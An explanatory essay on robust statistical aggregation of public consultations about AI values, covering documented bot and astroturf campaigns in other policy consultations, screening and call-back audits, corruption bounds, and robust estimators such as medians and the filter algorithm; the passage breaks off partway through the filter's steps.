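# Robust aggregation of coordinated input in public consultations on AI values

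## Consultations on AI values and how coordinated input enters them

In a public consultation on AI values, a developer or a government asks people how AI systems should behave, or how a country should govern them, and then acts on a summary of the answers. Companies that build language models write rules for them, such as when to refuse a request, whether to take a side in a political argument, and how much to warn users. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest such companies, have each asked about a thousand members of the public what those rules should be. Canada's government asked a broader set of questions in 2025 while preparing a national AI strategy, and more than eleven thousand people and organisations replied.

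Someone then has to condense thousands of votes, rankings or paragraphs into a short list of principles or a few pages for a minister. An organised group that submits enough responses can tilt the result, and how far depends as much on the method of summary as on the size of the group. Robust statistics, the branch of statistics that deals with partly wrong or malicious data, gives fairly precise answers for some methods, under assumptions that real consultations do not always meet.

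The target population is the people whose views the organiser wants to measure, for instance all adults in the United States. An estimator is a rule that turns the submissions into a summary of that population's views. Examples include a percentage in favour, an average rating, and a chain of language models that summarises the main themes in the answers. Anyone may take part in an open call, whereas in an invited sample the organiser draws participants at random from a list of eligible people (the sampling frame).

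Coordinated submissions are submissions that one party organises, whether it sends them from fake accounts, in the names of people who did not consent, or through real supporters. The corrupted share, ε, is the fraction of received submissions that do not come from honest members of the target population answering for themselves. Coordinated and corrupted submissions overlap, but residents who paste in a campaign's paragraph because they agree with it send coordinated submissions that do not add to ε. A person abroad who falsely ticks the box marked "resident" adds to ε even if nobody organised the submission.

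### What the exercises collect

Anthropic ran its exercise in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey meant to gather the views of US adults. A survey company recruited 1,002 people to match that population on age, gender, income and geography. The researchers also screened out people with no familiarity with generative AI, because a pilot without the filter had produced poor data. They therefore surveyed only Americans who had some familiarity with the technology, rather than US adults in general. The recruitment was close to an invited sample, but members of commercial panels generally sign themselves up, and the reliability of paid panels is a separate problem.

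Participants used a modified version of Polis, an online platform where people vote "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure" on short statements and add their own. The team supplied the first 21 statements. Participants could add a statement only after casting 30 votes, or after voting on every available statement if there were fewer than 30, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. The 1,002 participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Huang and colleagues report an average of 34 votes per person, but their totals give 38 votes per person and 34 per statement.

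Moderators removed duplicate, abusive, irrelevant and unintelligible statements and reworded others, which left 275. The team then chose among these for a "constitution", the written list of principles that Anthropic's training method takes as its input. They ranked the statements by the product of the estimated agreement rates in each opinion group, and worked down from the top until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the constitution Anthropic already used. The cutoff was 0.723 on a scale from 0 to 1. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that there was no "true" reference point for this threshold. It still matters, because a small difference in score near the cutoff determined whether a statement was used to train a model.

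The researchers then trained one model on the public's constitution and one on Anthropic's. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias across nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. The votes therefore affected a model's behavior, though this was a research experiment and is now three years old.

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, all able to read English. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where the ideal answer is a matter of opinion, ranked four candidate responses to each, and gave reasons. OpenAI did not ask participants to comment on the Model Spec, the long document that sets out how it wants its models to behave, but had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Spec. Participants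 agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time.

Where the model's rankings differed from the crowd's, a researcher or an automated loop proposed a change to the Spec. The automated loop kept the proposals that brought the model's rankings closer to the crowd's. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, deferring some and setting others aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. It did not take the final proposals back to the participants, which it lists as a limitation.

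The same study also produced ratings, which OpenAI released in January 2026. As Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, explain, participants saw six criteria for a good response to each prompt (that it should cite evidence, say, or avoid taking sides) and rated each from −10, for "avoid this", to 10, for "do this". They could also write criteria of their own and rate those. Language-model classifiers threw out entries such as "+1" along with vague or self-contradictory ones, and 986 prompts with around 15,000 criteria survived. To score a new response, Hitzig and colleagues add up the weights of the criteria it satisfies and divide by the highest achievable total. The weight of a criterion is

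weight = (mean rating) × (number of raters)^(1/4).

The fourth root greatly reduces the effect of how many people rate a criterion. Participants never saw one another's written-in criteria, so exactly one person rated each of them. With invented ratings, a criterion that its author alone rates at 10 gets a weight of 10 × 1 = 10, the same as one that sixteen people rate at 5 on average (5 × 2 = 10). This is a defensible way to keep common views from drowning out rare ones among a thousand recruited participants, but it would be a poor rule for an open call, where the organiser cannot tell how many of the single authors are separate people. Hitzig and colleagues also publish a pruned version with up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt, which they say often reflects the dominant perspectives in the pool. In a follow-up study, raters preferred the higher-scoring of two responses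 a little over 60% of the time.

Canada's consultation was an open call that ran from 1 to 31 October 2025. *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), a summary from ISED, the federal department for innovation and industry, reports over 11,300 participants and over 64,600 responses to 26 questions. People tend to quote the second figure, which counts answers rather than participants and works out to between five and six answers per participant. About 83% of participants said they were writing as individuals and 17% for an organisation. The department either did not ask for or did not get much else about most of them. Only 3,146 gave an age group, and 1,860 gave a sector, of whom 35% worked in information technology. Of the 3,132 who gave a location for their organisation, around 2% put it outside Canada.

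People who answer an open call are not a random sample of those who could have answered, even when everyone is honest. Scassa points out in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that short deadlines favour those with time and resources. Checking for fraud cannot make the sample random.

### From answers to a table

Each of these datasets fits in a table with a row for each person and a column for each question. A Polis vote can be coded as 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass, with a blank if the person never saw the statement. Ratings need no conversion. A ranking of four responses needs four columns to record the position of each response, or six to record which response ranked higher in each pair.

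| Exercise | How people came in | Rows | Columns | What a cell holds | Cells filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Survey company recruited them | 1,002 | 275 statements | Agree, disagree or pass | At most 14% |
| OpenAI's 2025 survey | OpenAI recruited them | About 1,000 | 986 prompts kept | An order of four responses | About 2% |
| CoVal | The same people | About 1,000 | About 15,000 criteria | A rating from −10 to 10 | Under 2% |
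| Canada's AI consultation | Open call | Over 11,300 | 26 questions | Free text | About 22% |

The last column is approximate because it is calculated from the published totals, but it clearly shows that most people in each exercise gave no response to most questions. The result on any one question therefore rests on far fewer people than the total number of participants, so an attacker has fewer people to outnumber.

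Free-text answers must be converted to numbers before they can go in the table. The older way is to count themes. The British health department did this in 2023 for a consultation on smoking and vaping that had 27 free-text boxes. Software grouped individuals' answers by the words they had in common. At least two officials then looked at each group of words with a sample of quotations and gave it a theme, and the department tagged each answer with one or more themes. Each theme becomes a column in the table, with 1 for people who raised it and 0 for people who did not. The other way is to have a language model convert each answer into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers built so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. Each number goes in its own unnamed column.

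Canada's department, ISED, used commercial survey software that analyses sentiment, keywords and topics, and built its own pipeline from four language models by Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models read the submissions, identified common themes, and sorted responses by question, policy area and sentiment. Human reviewers checked and refined the output. ISED calls the result "thorough, unbiased reporting in record time". It describes no check for duplicated or coordinated submissions in the overview of its method.

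"Unbiased" is a strong word here, and others have disputed it without suggesting that there was an attack. Geist, in *An Illusion of Consensus*, made his own AI summaries of the 32 expert reports that accompanied the consultation and found that the government's version had softened their disagreements, particularly over how quickly and how broadly to regulate. His comparison did not cover the public's answers. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* used keyword analysis on those and found a divided public, about as concerned with harms as it was excited by economic benefits. The summarising model is part of the estimator. If it writes that "many" respondents raised a concern, that word depends on a count, so anyone who can inflate the count can change the summary. If it only lists the themes it found, volume matters less, but a campaign may need only a modest number of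 answers to get its theme on the list.

### Recorded campaigns in other policy fields

The documented cases of coordinated input come from older kinds of consultation, on broadband, heating and tobacco. One of the largest occurred in 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules. The New York Attorney General's office reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. Broadband companies had paid for a campaign supporting repeal that filed about 8.5 million comments, nearly all in the names of real people who had not agreed to them. A college student who opposed repeal used software to file about 7.7 million under invented names.

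Those two campaigns need different defences. The consultation's organiser can detect invented people by looking up their names in an electoral roll or a customer list. That check misses borrowed identities, because the people exist and live at the addresses given, so the surest way to catch them is to ask those people whether they sent the submissions.

According to the UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024), 118,756 responses arrived between October and December 2023. The department rejected 90,835 of them (76%) as fraudulent, leaving 27,921. The rejected responses did not follow the path that a person filling in the form by hand would have taken. Many were duplicates sent at high frequency from a small number of internet addresses.

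Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath re-examined the episode in the journal *Tobacco Control* in October 2026, using a freedom-of-information request. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) recounts their findings. None of the rejected responses contained free text. All but two answered only three questions, and over 99.9% of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. If the department had counted every response, 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions, but with the rejected responses excluded, 79.6% supported them.

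Roughly a fifth of the 27,921 remaining respondents did not support the restrictions, or about 5,700 people if everyone answered. Adding some 90,800 automated opponents brings the total to about 96,500 out of 118,756, or 81%. The result reversed because the estimator was a plain percentage and three quarters of the responses were automated.

The evidence does not establish that the bots used AI, although much of the press called this an attack by "AI bots". The government wrote of "automated programmes, commonly known as bots". According to Bot Mutiny, Maani and Gilmore also write of bots and automated responses without saying what technology produced them. The term "AI" comes from *The Guardian*'s report. A program does not need a language model to tick three boxes 90,000 times. IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses* adds that the submissions contained "heavily duplicated wording",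 which is hard to reconcile with responses that contained no wording.

The British figures call for caution for two further reasons. First, Maani and Gilmore could not check the classification, because the department has not disclosed its detection method in detail and refused to release the metadata. They also could not say who sent the responses. Second, 76% is only the share that the department caught. Those submissions were crude enough for a check of the survey flow to expose, and the published figures don't show how many of the 27,921 responses that passed came from someone more careful.

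The South Coast case in California is less clear, and probably more typical of what organisers will face. In June 2025 the air-quality regulator for the Los Angeles region voted down a fee on new gas furnaces and water heaters. It had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the fee through CiviClick, a company that sells an "AI-powered" platform for advocacy campaigns. The agency usually gets a handful of comments on an item. The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* reports that when staff contacted a small number of the supposed senders, five replied, and three of those said they knew nothing about the message. CiviClick's chief executive suggested that they had forgotten. He also said that the company had not used AI to write the letters in this campaign.

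Accounts differ on whether those emails came from real residents whom a lobbying campaign had contacted and persuaded, or whether somebody sent at least some of them using people's names without permission. ε might be close to zero in the first case but could be large in the second. The agency's table of comments would look the same either way, and the agency said it had too few replies to draw a conclusion.

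Campaigns commonly mobilise supporters to respond to consultations. Davey (2023), in *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text*, reported a study that found template text from an industry-led campaign in 26% of individual responses to an Australian consultation on vaping. In an earlier British consultation on plain packaging for tobacco, 665,989 of 668,433 responses (more than 99%) were campaign responses. Many of these respondents presumably meant what they sent, so deleting all campaign responses as spam silences real members of the target population. But counting them all at face value measures which campaign is better at reaching its supporters.

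Financial rewards make this boundary even harder to draw. The Irish Times' *Vaping firm used financial incentives for consultation submissions government told* (2024) reports an allegation that a company rewarded people for responding to an Irish consultation, which received 15,821 responses. A respondent who takes a reward belongs in ε only if they state the company's opinion rather than one they already held. The Irish health department could not have made this distinction, because it collected no identifying information and accepted anyone who ticked "resident of Ireland". It said that it therefore could not identify any response as fraudulent, although a US-based lobbying group had publicised the consultation abroad.

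None of these campaigns targeted a consultation on AI values, so they show neither that such consultations have been attacked nor that they are safe. Anthropic and OpenAI recruited their participants, which gave outside groups little opportunity to flood the consultations with responses. Canada's consultation was open to anyone, on a subject in which many companies and campaigners have a stake, and the method its organisers describe includes no step that would have revealed a coordinated campaign.

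## Estimating the corrupted share and its effect on one question

After a consultation closes, the organiser needs an estimate of the corrupted share, ε, to interpret the results, and can usually only give a range. Calculating the range of possible results from ε takes two lines of arithmetic. Estimating ε is much harder and depends on what the attackers were able to do.

In additive corruption, attackers add false submissions and leave the honest ones alone, as the bots did in the British vaping consultation. In subtractive corruption, they remove honest submissions or stop people from sending them. In replacement corruption, they do both, so each false submission takes the place of an honest one.

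Blanc and Valiant (2026), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, fit all three into one framework by putting a price on each change. Leaving a data point alone costs nothing, a change that the attacker cannot make costs infinity, and the average cost over the sample may not exceed 1. If every change costs 1/ε, the attacker can afford to alter a fraction ε of the sample, which is replacement corruption. The same scheme can describe someone who tampers with recorded answers but cannot touch the respondents' details, because any change to the details then has an infinite price. (Blanc and Valiant also distinguish attackers who see the sample first from those who do not, which matters later.)

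ε does not measure subtractive corruption. If someone keeps two hundred people from answering but every submission received is honest, ε is zero even though the result may be wrong. The methods below deal only with false submissions in the table.

For an open call, additive corruption is usually the right model, since one more response does not push out another. In a survey limited to 1,000 places, each false participant takes a place from someone else. If the people displaced are a random cross-section, the remaining honest answers are still a fair sample and the additive formulas hold. If the attackers can choose whom they displace, the organiser needs the wider replacement bounds.

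### Screening for duplicates and odd metadata

The easiest check is to look for submissions that resemble one another or that no human could plausibly have sent. DSIT's *Growing up in the online world* (2026) describes current practice at the British government's technology department, which received 116,211 responses to a consultation on children's lives online. For the main questionnaire, the department recorded IP addresses and start and finish times, then looked for many responses from one address, responses with identical text, and people who finished too fast. The shorter surveys for parents and children included questions meant to catch bots and measures to prevent duplicate entries.

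DSIT counted 33,141 campaign responses separately, a bit over a quarter of the total. This is a sensible way to handle coordinated submissions. But it also says it will exclude or caveat responses that are likely to be "non-genuine or coordinated", which puts a parent who pasted in a charity's paragraph in the same category as a bot. It did not remove people who answered through more than one route.

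A screen flags some share f of the submissions, and it is tempting to read f as ε. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026), a press release, credits Maani and Gilmore with finding that bots generated 76% of the responses on vaping. That figure is the share that the health department's screen flagged. The flagged share equals ε only if the screen makes no mistakes, or if its mistakes happen to cancel. If the screen catches a share s of the corrupted submissions and wrongly flags a share w of the honest ones, then

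f = sε + w(1 − ε), so ε = (f − w)/(s − w).

The UK government wrote that it had "unambiguously identified" the 90,835 responses as automated. That amounts to a claim that w is close to zero, but it gives no estimate of s. Suppose, for illustration, that the screen caught 95% of the false responses. Then there were about 95,600 of them, and the roughly 4,800 that it missed make up 17% of the 27,921 responses that the department analysed. If the screen caught 99%, about 3% of the analysed responses were false. Even a very good screen can leave a sizeable ε when false responses outnumber honest ones several times over.

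Comparing answers helps least with tick boxes. A form with three questions and three options for each allows only 27 sets of answers, so thousands of honest people will match exactly. The vaping bots wrote no text, and the department relied on timing, addresses and the path taken through the form to detect them.

Free text gives a duplicate check more to compare, but the check assumes that a campaign will reuse a template because fresh wording takes effort. That assumption is much weaker now that a language model can express one argument in thousands of ways almost effortlessly. DutchNews.nl's *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules* reports on a tool from the tobacco company that helped people write responses to a European consultation. Philip Morris said that it used standard AI settings to make the texts readable, and denied steering anyone. A group of Dutch lung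 specialists complained that the tool helped opponents of the rules build their arguments but offered supporters nothing. Génération Sans Tabac's *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation*, from an anti-tobacco group, calls the episode massive manipulation. Whichever description is fair, two users of such a tool could easily submit the same argument without sharing a sentence.

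An organiser can respond by matching on meaning instead of wording, but this flags more honest people. Two strangers who both worry that chatbots flatter their users will write paragraphs with much the same meaning. Loosening the match raises both s and w, and beyond some point the screen mostly detects agreement. Smaller organisers may have no screen at all. IBTimes UK reports that researchers have warned that local councils often lack the technical resources.

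### Testing the answers and the accounts

False submissions that change a result must also change the distribution of answers, so the organiser can test for them even when each submission looks normal. Suppose the organiser knows from another source that 50% of honest respondents would choose "agree", but only 40% of submissions do. Additive corruption leaves the honest answers in place, so the share choosing "agree" is at least (1 − ε) × 50%. The corrupted share ε is therefore at least 1 − 0.40/0.50 = 20%. It could be higher, because the test would miss false submissions that copy the honest distribution, though these would not change the result on that question.

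*Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (Guo, Hu and Zhang, 2026) presents a fuller version for online ratings. The method takes a histogram of the ratings for one item over one period and computes its Wasserstein-1 distance from a reference histogram, which is the average distance that ratings would have to move to turn one into the other. Any finite sample differs a little from the reference by chance, so the method subtracts the average distance that chance alone would produce. It considers accounts only after this score is fixed. Each action an account takes adds the score for that period to the account's total, so accounts that repeatedly act where the ratings look distorted rank higher.

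The method was tested on historical Amazon reviews with synthetic attackers inserted. Results are given as AUC, the chance that the score ranks a random attacking account above a random ordinary one, where 0.5 is guessing. The AUC was 0.500 at the lowest level of account reuse and rose to 0.797 as the same false reviews came from fewer, busier accounts. In another test, the attack changed the spread of ratings but left the average unchanged. A check on averages did no better than chance, while the Wasserstein score reached an AUC of 0.909, so an organiser should compare whole histograms.

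The account-scoring step is of little use in a one-off consultation, where most people answer once. Guo and colleagues explicitly exclude one-off attacks and disposable identities from their scope. The step might suit a company that polls the same users every month.

The histogram step carries over, provided that the organiser has a reference, and this is where I'd expect most attempts to fail.

 

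Nobody has a trusted record of how honest people answer a new question about chatbots. DSIT commissioned two nationally representative panel surveys alongside its open ones, with 14,028 responses between them, but any difference between the panel and open results would combine the effects of corruption and self-selection.

An organiser can also use the consultation itself as a reference by comparing each day's answers with those of the other days. A spike shows which days to check, but it doesn't prove that a bot was involved, because a newsletter to real supporters produces the same kind of spike. Background questions can help too. Bot Mutiny reports that nearly all the flagged vaping responses listed social media as how the sender had heard about the consultation. Such uniform answers would be odd in any real crowd.

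### Call-back audits

The most direct way to estimate ε is to contact the named senders of a random sample of submissions and ask whether they sent them. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the South Coast regulator grew suspicious after reviewing language patterns and metadata, then contacted about 175 of the emails' named senders. Five replied, and three of them said they had not sent a comment. The other two confirmed theirs, according to GovTech.

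Three out of five is 60%, but five replies carry very little information. The Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, contains every true share p that satisfies

(p̂ − p)² ≤ z² p(1 − p)/n,

where p̂ is the observed share, n is the number of replies, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p̂ = 0.6 and n = 5, the interval runs from roughly 23% to 88%. (The simpler textbook formula gives an upper limit of 103%, one reason to avoid it for small samples.)

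Even that range is too narrow, because it treats the five people who replied as a random draw from the 175 contacted. The impersonated share would be about 2% (3/175) if all 170 people who didn't reply had sent their emails, and about 99% (173/175) if none had. The direction of the bias is unclear. Someone whose name a stranger has used may be angry enough to reply, but may also mistake the agency's message for spam. If impersonated people were twice as likely to reply as genuine senders, the true share among those contacted would be about 43%, and if they were half as likely, 75%.

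If the agency picked the 175 by choosing the emails that looked most suspicious, even a full set of replies would have overstated ε for the whole batch. In a second Californian case, Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) cites the San Francisco Chronicle as confirming that at least 10 emails to the Bay Area's air regulator were sent in people's names without their consent. The Sierra Club had a side in that dispute. If the count is right, it shows that impersonation happened, but it can't be converted into a share without knowing how many people the newspaper asked.

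To estimate an ε near 10% to within three points, an organiser needs about 380 replies. At South Coast's reply rate of 3%, that means contacting more than 13,000 people. It is better to choose a small sample and follow up persistently. Suppose an organiser contacts 200 people by email, then by phone, then by letter, and gets 160 replies, of which 16 are denials. Whatever the other 40 would have said, the share in that sample lies between 8% and 28%. That range is wide but usable, and each extra reply narrows it.

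An organiser who also runs a screen should audit the flagged and unflagged submissions separately. In the unflagged group, the share of people who deny sending the submission estimates ε for the submissions that will count. In the flagged group, the people who confirm sending theirs show how many real people the screen would exclude. The audit works only if the form asked for contact details, and it misses people who sent a submission themselves but were paid to state someone else's opinion.

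### Bounds on support for one proposal

Say that 62% of submissions support a proposed rule for a chatbot, and that the screen and the audit together put ε at 10%. Both numbers are invented. Under additive corruption, the observed support q mixes the support p among honest respondents with the support r among corrupted submissions:

q = (1 − ε)p + εr, so p = (q − εr)/(1 − ε).

Nobody knows r, but it must lie between 0 and 1. Putting in those two extremes gives

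(q − ε)/(1 − ε) ≤ p ≤ q/(1 − ε).

Of 1,000 submissions, 620 are in favour and 100 are false. If all the false ones are in favour, honest support is 520 out of 900, or 57.8%. If none are, it is 620 out of 900, or 68.9%.

The interval is ε/(1 − ε) wide, about 11 points here. Sampling error adds about three points at each end for 900 honest respondents, assuming they are a random sample. Collecting more submissions, say 100,000, would almost eliminate the sampling error but would not narrow the 11-point interval. If attackers can replace honest submissions of their choice, honest support could lie anywhere from q − ε to q + ε, here 52% to 72%.

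A decision is unsafe when its threshold falls inside the interval. If the organiser promised to adopt any rule with at least 60% support, the decision in the example would be unsafe, because honest support could be on either side of 60%. With a simple majority threshold, it would be safe. The organiser can also calculate how large ε must be before the decision could be wrong. This value is (q − t)/(1 − t) if the proposal passed the threshold t, and 1 − q/t if it missed.

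| Threshold for adoption | Result at 62% observed support | ε at which the result becomes unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Adopt | 24% |
| 55% | Adopt | 16% |
| 60% | Adopt | 5% |
| 65% | Reject | 5% |
| 70% | Reject | 11% |

These figures are worth publishing even when the organiser has no good estimate of ε, since readers can judge for themselves whether 5% or 24% is plausible. In the British vaping case, 79.6% of the responses that passed the screen supported restrictions. False supporters would have to make up 59% of those responses before support among honest respondents fell to half. The department's conclusion therefore holds even if the screen missed a fairly large share of false responses.

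### Mean, trimmed mean and median

Many consultations ask for a rating, which lets the organiser choose among estimators. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number. The trimmed mean is the mean of the answers that remain after dropping a fixed share of the lowest and highest. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted.

The breakdown point is the corrupted share at which attackers can push the result as far as they like. If answers could be any number, a single extreme answer could move the mean any distance, so its breakdown point is effectively zero. The breakdown point is 10% for a trimmed mean that drops a tenth of the answers at each end, and 50% for the median. The mean is less fragile when answers are limited to a scale from 0 to 10, because a corrupted share of 10% can then shift it by at most one point.

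How far the median shifts depends on how the honest answers are spread. If all the attackers answer 10 and ε is below one half, the lower half of the submissions is entirely honest. Half of all submissions equals a fraction 1/(2(1 − ε)) of the honest ones, so the median lands on that quantile of the honest answers. At ε = 10% the quantile is 0.556, meaning about 56% of honest respondents gave that answer or a lower one. At ε = 50% the quantile is 1, which is the highest honest answer.

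Whether a move from the 50th to the 56th percentile matters depends on the question, as two invented sets of 900 honest answers show. In the clustered set, 270 people answer 5, with 180 each at 4 and 6, 90 each at 3 and 7, and 45 each at 2 and 8. In the split set, 468 people answer 2 and 432 answer 8. Attackers then add 100 answers of 10 to each set.

| Honest answers | Estimator | Before | After |
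|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered | Mean | 5.00 | 5.50 |
| Clustered | Trimmed mean (a tenth off each end) | 5.00 | 5.31 |
| Clustered | Median | 5 | 5 |
| Split | Mean | 4.88 | 5.39 |
| Split | Trimmed mean (a tenth off each end) | 4.85 | 5.24 |
| Split | Median | 2 | 8 |

The median does best on the clustered answers and by far the worst on the split ones, where a tenth of the submissions moves it from one camp to the other. Questions about AI values can easily divide people this way, so the organiser should look at the histogram before choosing the median. The organiser can also check for the problem by bounding the honest median. Under additive corruption, it lies between the (1 − ε)/2 and (1 + ε)/2 quantiles of the received answers, which are the 45th and 55th percentiles at ε = 10%. Both percentiles are 5 for the clustered set, but they are 2 and 8 for the split set, so the organiser should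 not report a single number there.

*Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2025) gives some theoretical support for the trimmed mean. It studies a panel of experts who each give a yes-or-no report about some fact, while up to k of them collude and know what the others said. If the penalty is the absolute error and the adversaries' share is small enough, the best rule in the worst case is to drop the k lowest and k highest reports and average the rest. If adversaries make up a share γ of the panel, the bound on the extra loss they cause grows with γ/(1 − 2γ), which goes to infinity as γ approaches one half.

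That result does not apply directly to a consultation. The experts are trying to identify a fact, so the rule can reasonably lean towards the majority. Trimming a tenth off each end of the yes-or-no example turns 62% support into 65%. An organiser estimating support among honest respondents does better with the midpoint of the earlier bounds, 63.3%, which can be wrong by at most 5.6 points, against 7.2 for the trimmed figure. Guo and Kong also find that under broader assumptions about what experts know and can report, a small group of adversaries can do serious damage to any rule.

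### Why one half is the limit

No estimator that uses only the answers can have a breakdown point above one half. If half the submissions are 0 and half are some number M, the honest people may have answered 0 and the attackers M, or the other way round. The data are identical in both cases, so the estimator must return the same result, which is off by M/2 or more in at least one of them. Since M can be as large as the scale permits, a corrupted share of one half is enough to break any such estimator, including a median, a trimmed mean or a language model that summarises the responses.

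In the vaping consultation, ε was at least 76%, if the department's classification is right. Of all responses, 81.3% opposed the restrictions. Someone who knew the exact value of ε, but not which responses were false, could have concluded only that between about 20% and 100% of honest respondents were opposed. The median response would have been opposition, and a trimmed mean could not have been used, because it would have had to drop three quarters of the answers from each end.

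The department got a usable answer because response times, IP addresses and impossible routes through the form showed which group of responses was automated. The table of answers contained a hint, since almost all the false responses answered only three questions. But recognising that as a sign of fraud requires knowing how real people fill in a long form, and that knowledge comes from outside the table. Other ways of coping with a corrupted majority also need outside information, such as a small set of responses that the organiser trusts.

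### Exaggeration

Real participants can also distort a result by overstating their views, and identity checks won't catch them. For example, if five people's preferred levels of caution for a chatbot, on a scale from 0 to 10, are 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, the mean is 5.4. If the person who prefers 7 answers 10 instead, the mean rises to 6.0, which is closer to what that person wants. Exaggerating also works under a trimmed mean that drops the lowest and highest answers, where the same change raises the result from 5.33 to 6.0.

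If the person at 7 answers 10 instead, the median stays at 5 because their answer was already above it. They could move the median only by answering below 5, which could only move it further from 7. The same reasoning holds for anyone on either side, so the median is strategyproof, meaning no participant gains by misreporting. This assumes that each person has one preferred point and likes results less the further they fall from it in either direction.

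Coordinating their answers doesn't help groups of real participants either. To raise the median, someone at or below it has to answer above it, which moves the result further from that person's own preference. A campaign that tells its supporters to answer 10 instead of 7 doesn't change the median if 7 is already above it. The same instruction would raise a mean, as in the CoVal ratings from −10 to 10.

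This protection applies only to how strongly people answer. A campaign that adds respondents, real or invented, still moves the median by the amounts calculated above.

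## Aggregating many questions at once

In a consultation with 100 questions, attackers can try to influence 100 results with one set of false submissions. The bounds for a single question still hold for each question, but organisers often use the answers together. CoVal's scores sum the weights of many criteria, and OpenAI compared whole sets of rankings with its Model Spec. Shifts too small to change any one result can then add up.

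The average answers to d questions form a vector, or list of d numbers. The usual measure of how far attackers have moved this vector is straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts on each question. If attackers shift every average by ε, the distance is ε√d. At ε = 10%, that is 0.1 for one question and 1.0 for 100. The distance is also the largest change that the attack can cause in any weighted sum of the average answers whose squared weights add up to 1.

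Asking more questions also helps the defence, because false submissions that push many answers the same way leave a pattern across the table. An estimator that handles each question separately cannot use that pattern.

### Medians for more than one question

The simplest way to extend the median to many questions is to take it separately for each one, which gives the coordinate-wise median. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019) point out in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* that an estimate that can be off by ε on each question can be off by ε√d overall, where d is the number of questions. For example, if the honest answers to each of 100 rating questions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and ε is 10%, the move to the 56th percentile calculated earlier shifts each median by 0.14. Together, the 100 shifts make a distance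 of 1.4.

The median does worse on yes/no questions. If honest opinion is evenly split on all 100 questions and the attackers say yes to everything, 55% of the received answers to each question are yes, so every median is yes. With yes coded as 1 and no as −1, the estimate is at a distance of 10 from the true average, which is zero on every question.

If each response is a point in d-dimensional space, the geometric median is the location with the smallest total distance to all the points. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, describe it as a tug-of-war in which every participant pulls with the same force at any distance. No minority can move the result arbitrarily far, so the breakdown point is one half, as for the ordinary median.

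Its weakness comes from the geometry of many dimensions. Honest responses lie at a distance of about √d from their centre, scattered in all directions. If attackers pull the estimate a distance t towards themselves, each honest response pulls it back along that line with a force of only about t/√d, since most of its pull goes sideways. The forces balance roughly when

(1 − ε) × t/√(t² + d) = ε,

which makes t about ε√d. Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016), in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*, use this kind of balance to prove that the error grows with √d. For 100 questions and ε = 10%, t is 1.1. The plain average of ±1 votes shifts by only 1.0 in the same situation, so the geometric median does slightly worse than no defence. It is still much safer than the average when answers have no upper limit, or when there are few questions. *RoPoLL* (2026) uses it to combine scores from panels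 of up to five language-model judges, and notes that it is not the theoretically best choice for large panels.

The geometric median also loses the ordinary median's protection against exaggeration. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give an example in which one of three voters, by misreporting, brings the result closer to their true position by a factor of nearly 1.15. They prove that no fixed limit on this gain holds in every case. But large gains require the voter's true position to be in a very particular place, and when there are many voters with smoothly distributed views, the gain has a limit that depends on the distribution. The problem is greatest when most disagreement runs along one dividing line. Voters can then gain by reporting positions nearer to that line, which makes the reported opinions look even more one-dimensional and strengthens the incentive for others to do the same. El-Mhamdi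 and colleagues suggest a "skewed" version that first rescales the questions to weaken the pull along polarised dimensions.

The Tukey median avoids the factor of √d. Any flat surface through a point divides the responses in two, and the point's depth is the smallest share of responses that any such surface leaves on one side. The Tukey median is the deepest point. It has to be near the middle of the responses in every direction, including the one in which all the small shifts add up, so for bell-shaped data its error is of order ε regardless of the number of questions.

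Checking every angle is difficult because the best known exact algorithms take time that grows exponentially with d. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) quotes a 1997 complaint by Peter Huber, one of the founders of robust statistics, that the highly robust methods of the day were unusable on a regression with a table of about 2,000 by 50. A modest consultation would produce a table of that size. Two groups found a way around the problem in 2016, and the more widely used of their methods is the filter.

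### How the filter works

The filter looks at one angle at a time and chooses the most suspicious. A direction here is a set of weights, one per question, whose squares add up to 1. Each respondent's position in that direction is the weighted sum of their answers. The direction that gives all 100 questions equal weight, for example, orders people by how often they say yes. The algorithm goes as follows:

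1. Give every response the same weight.
2. Compute the weighted mean of each question and the covariance matrix, a d-by-d table that records how the answers to each pair of questions vary together.
3. Find the direction in which responses vary most. (Mathematically, this is the matrix's top eigenvector, and the variance in that direction is its top eigenvalue.)
4. Compare that variance with the most that honest responses could plausibly produce. If it is no larger, stop and report the weighted mean.
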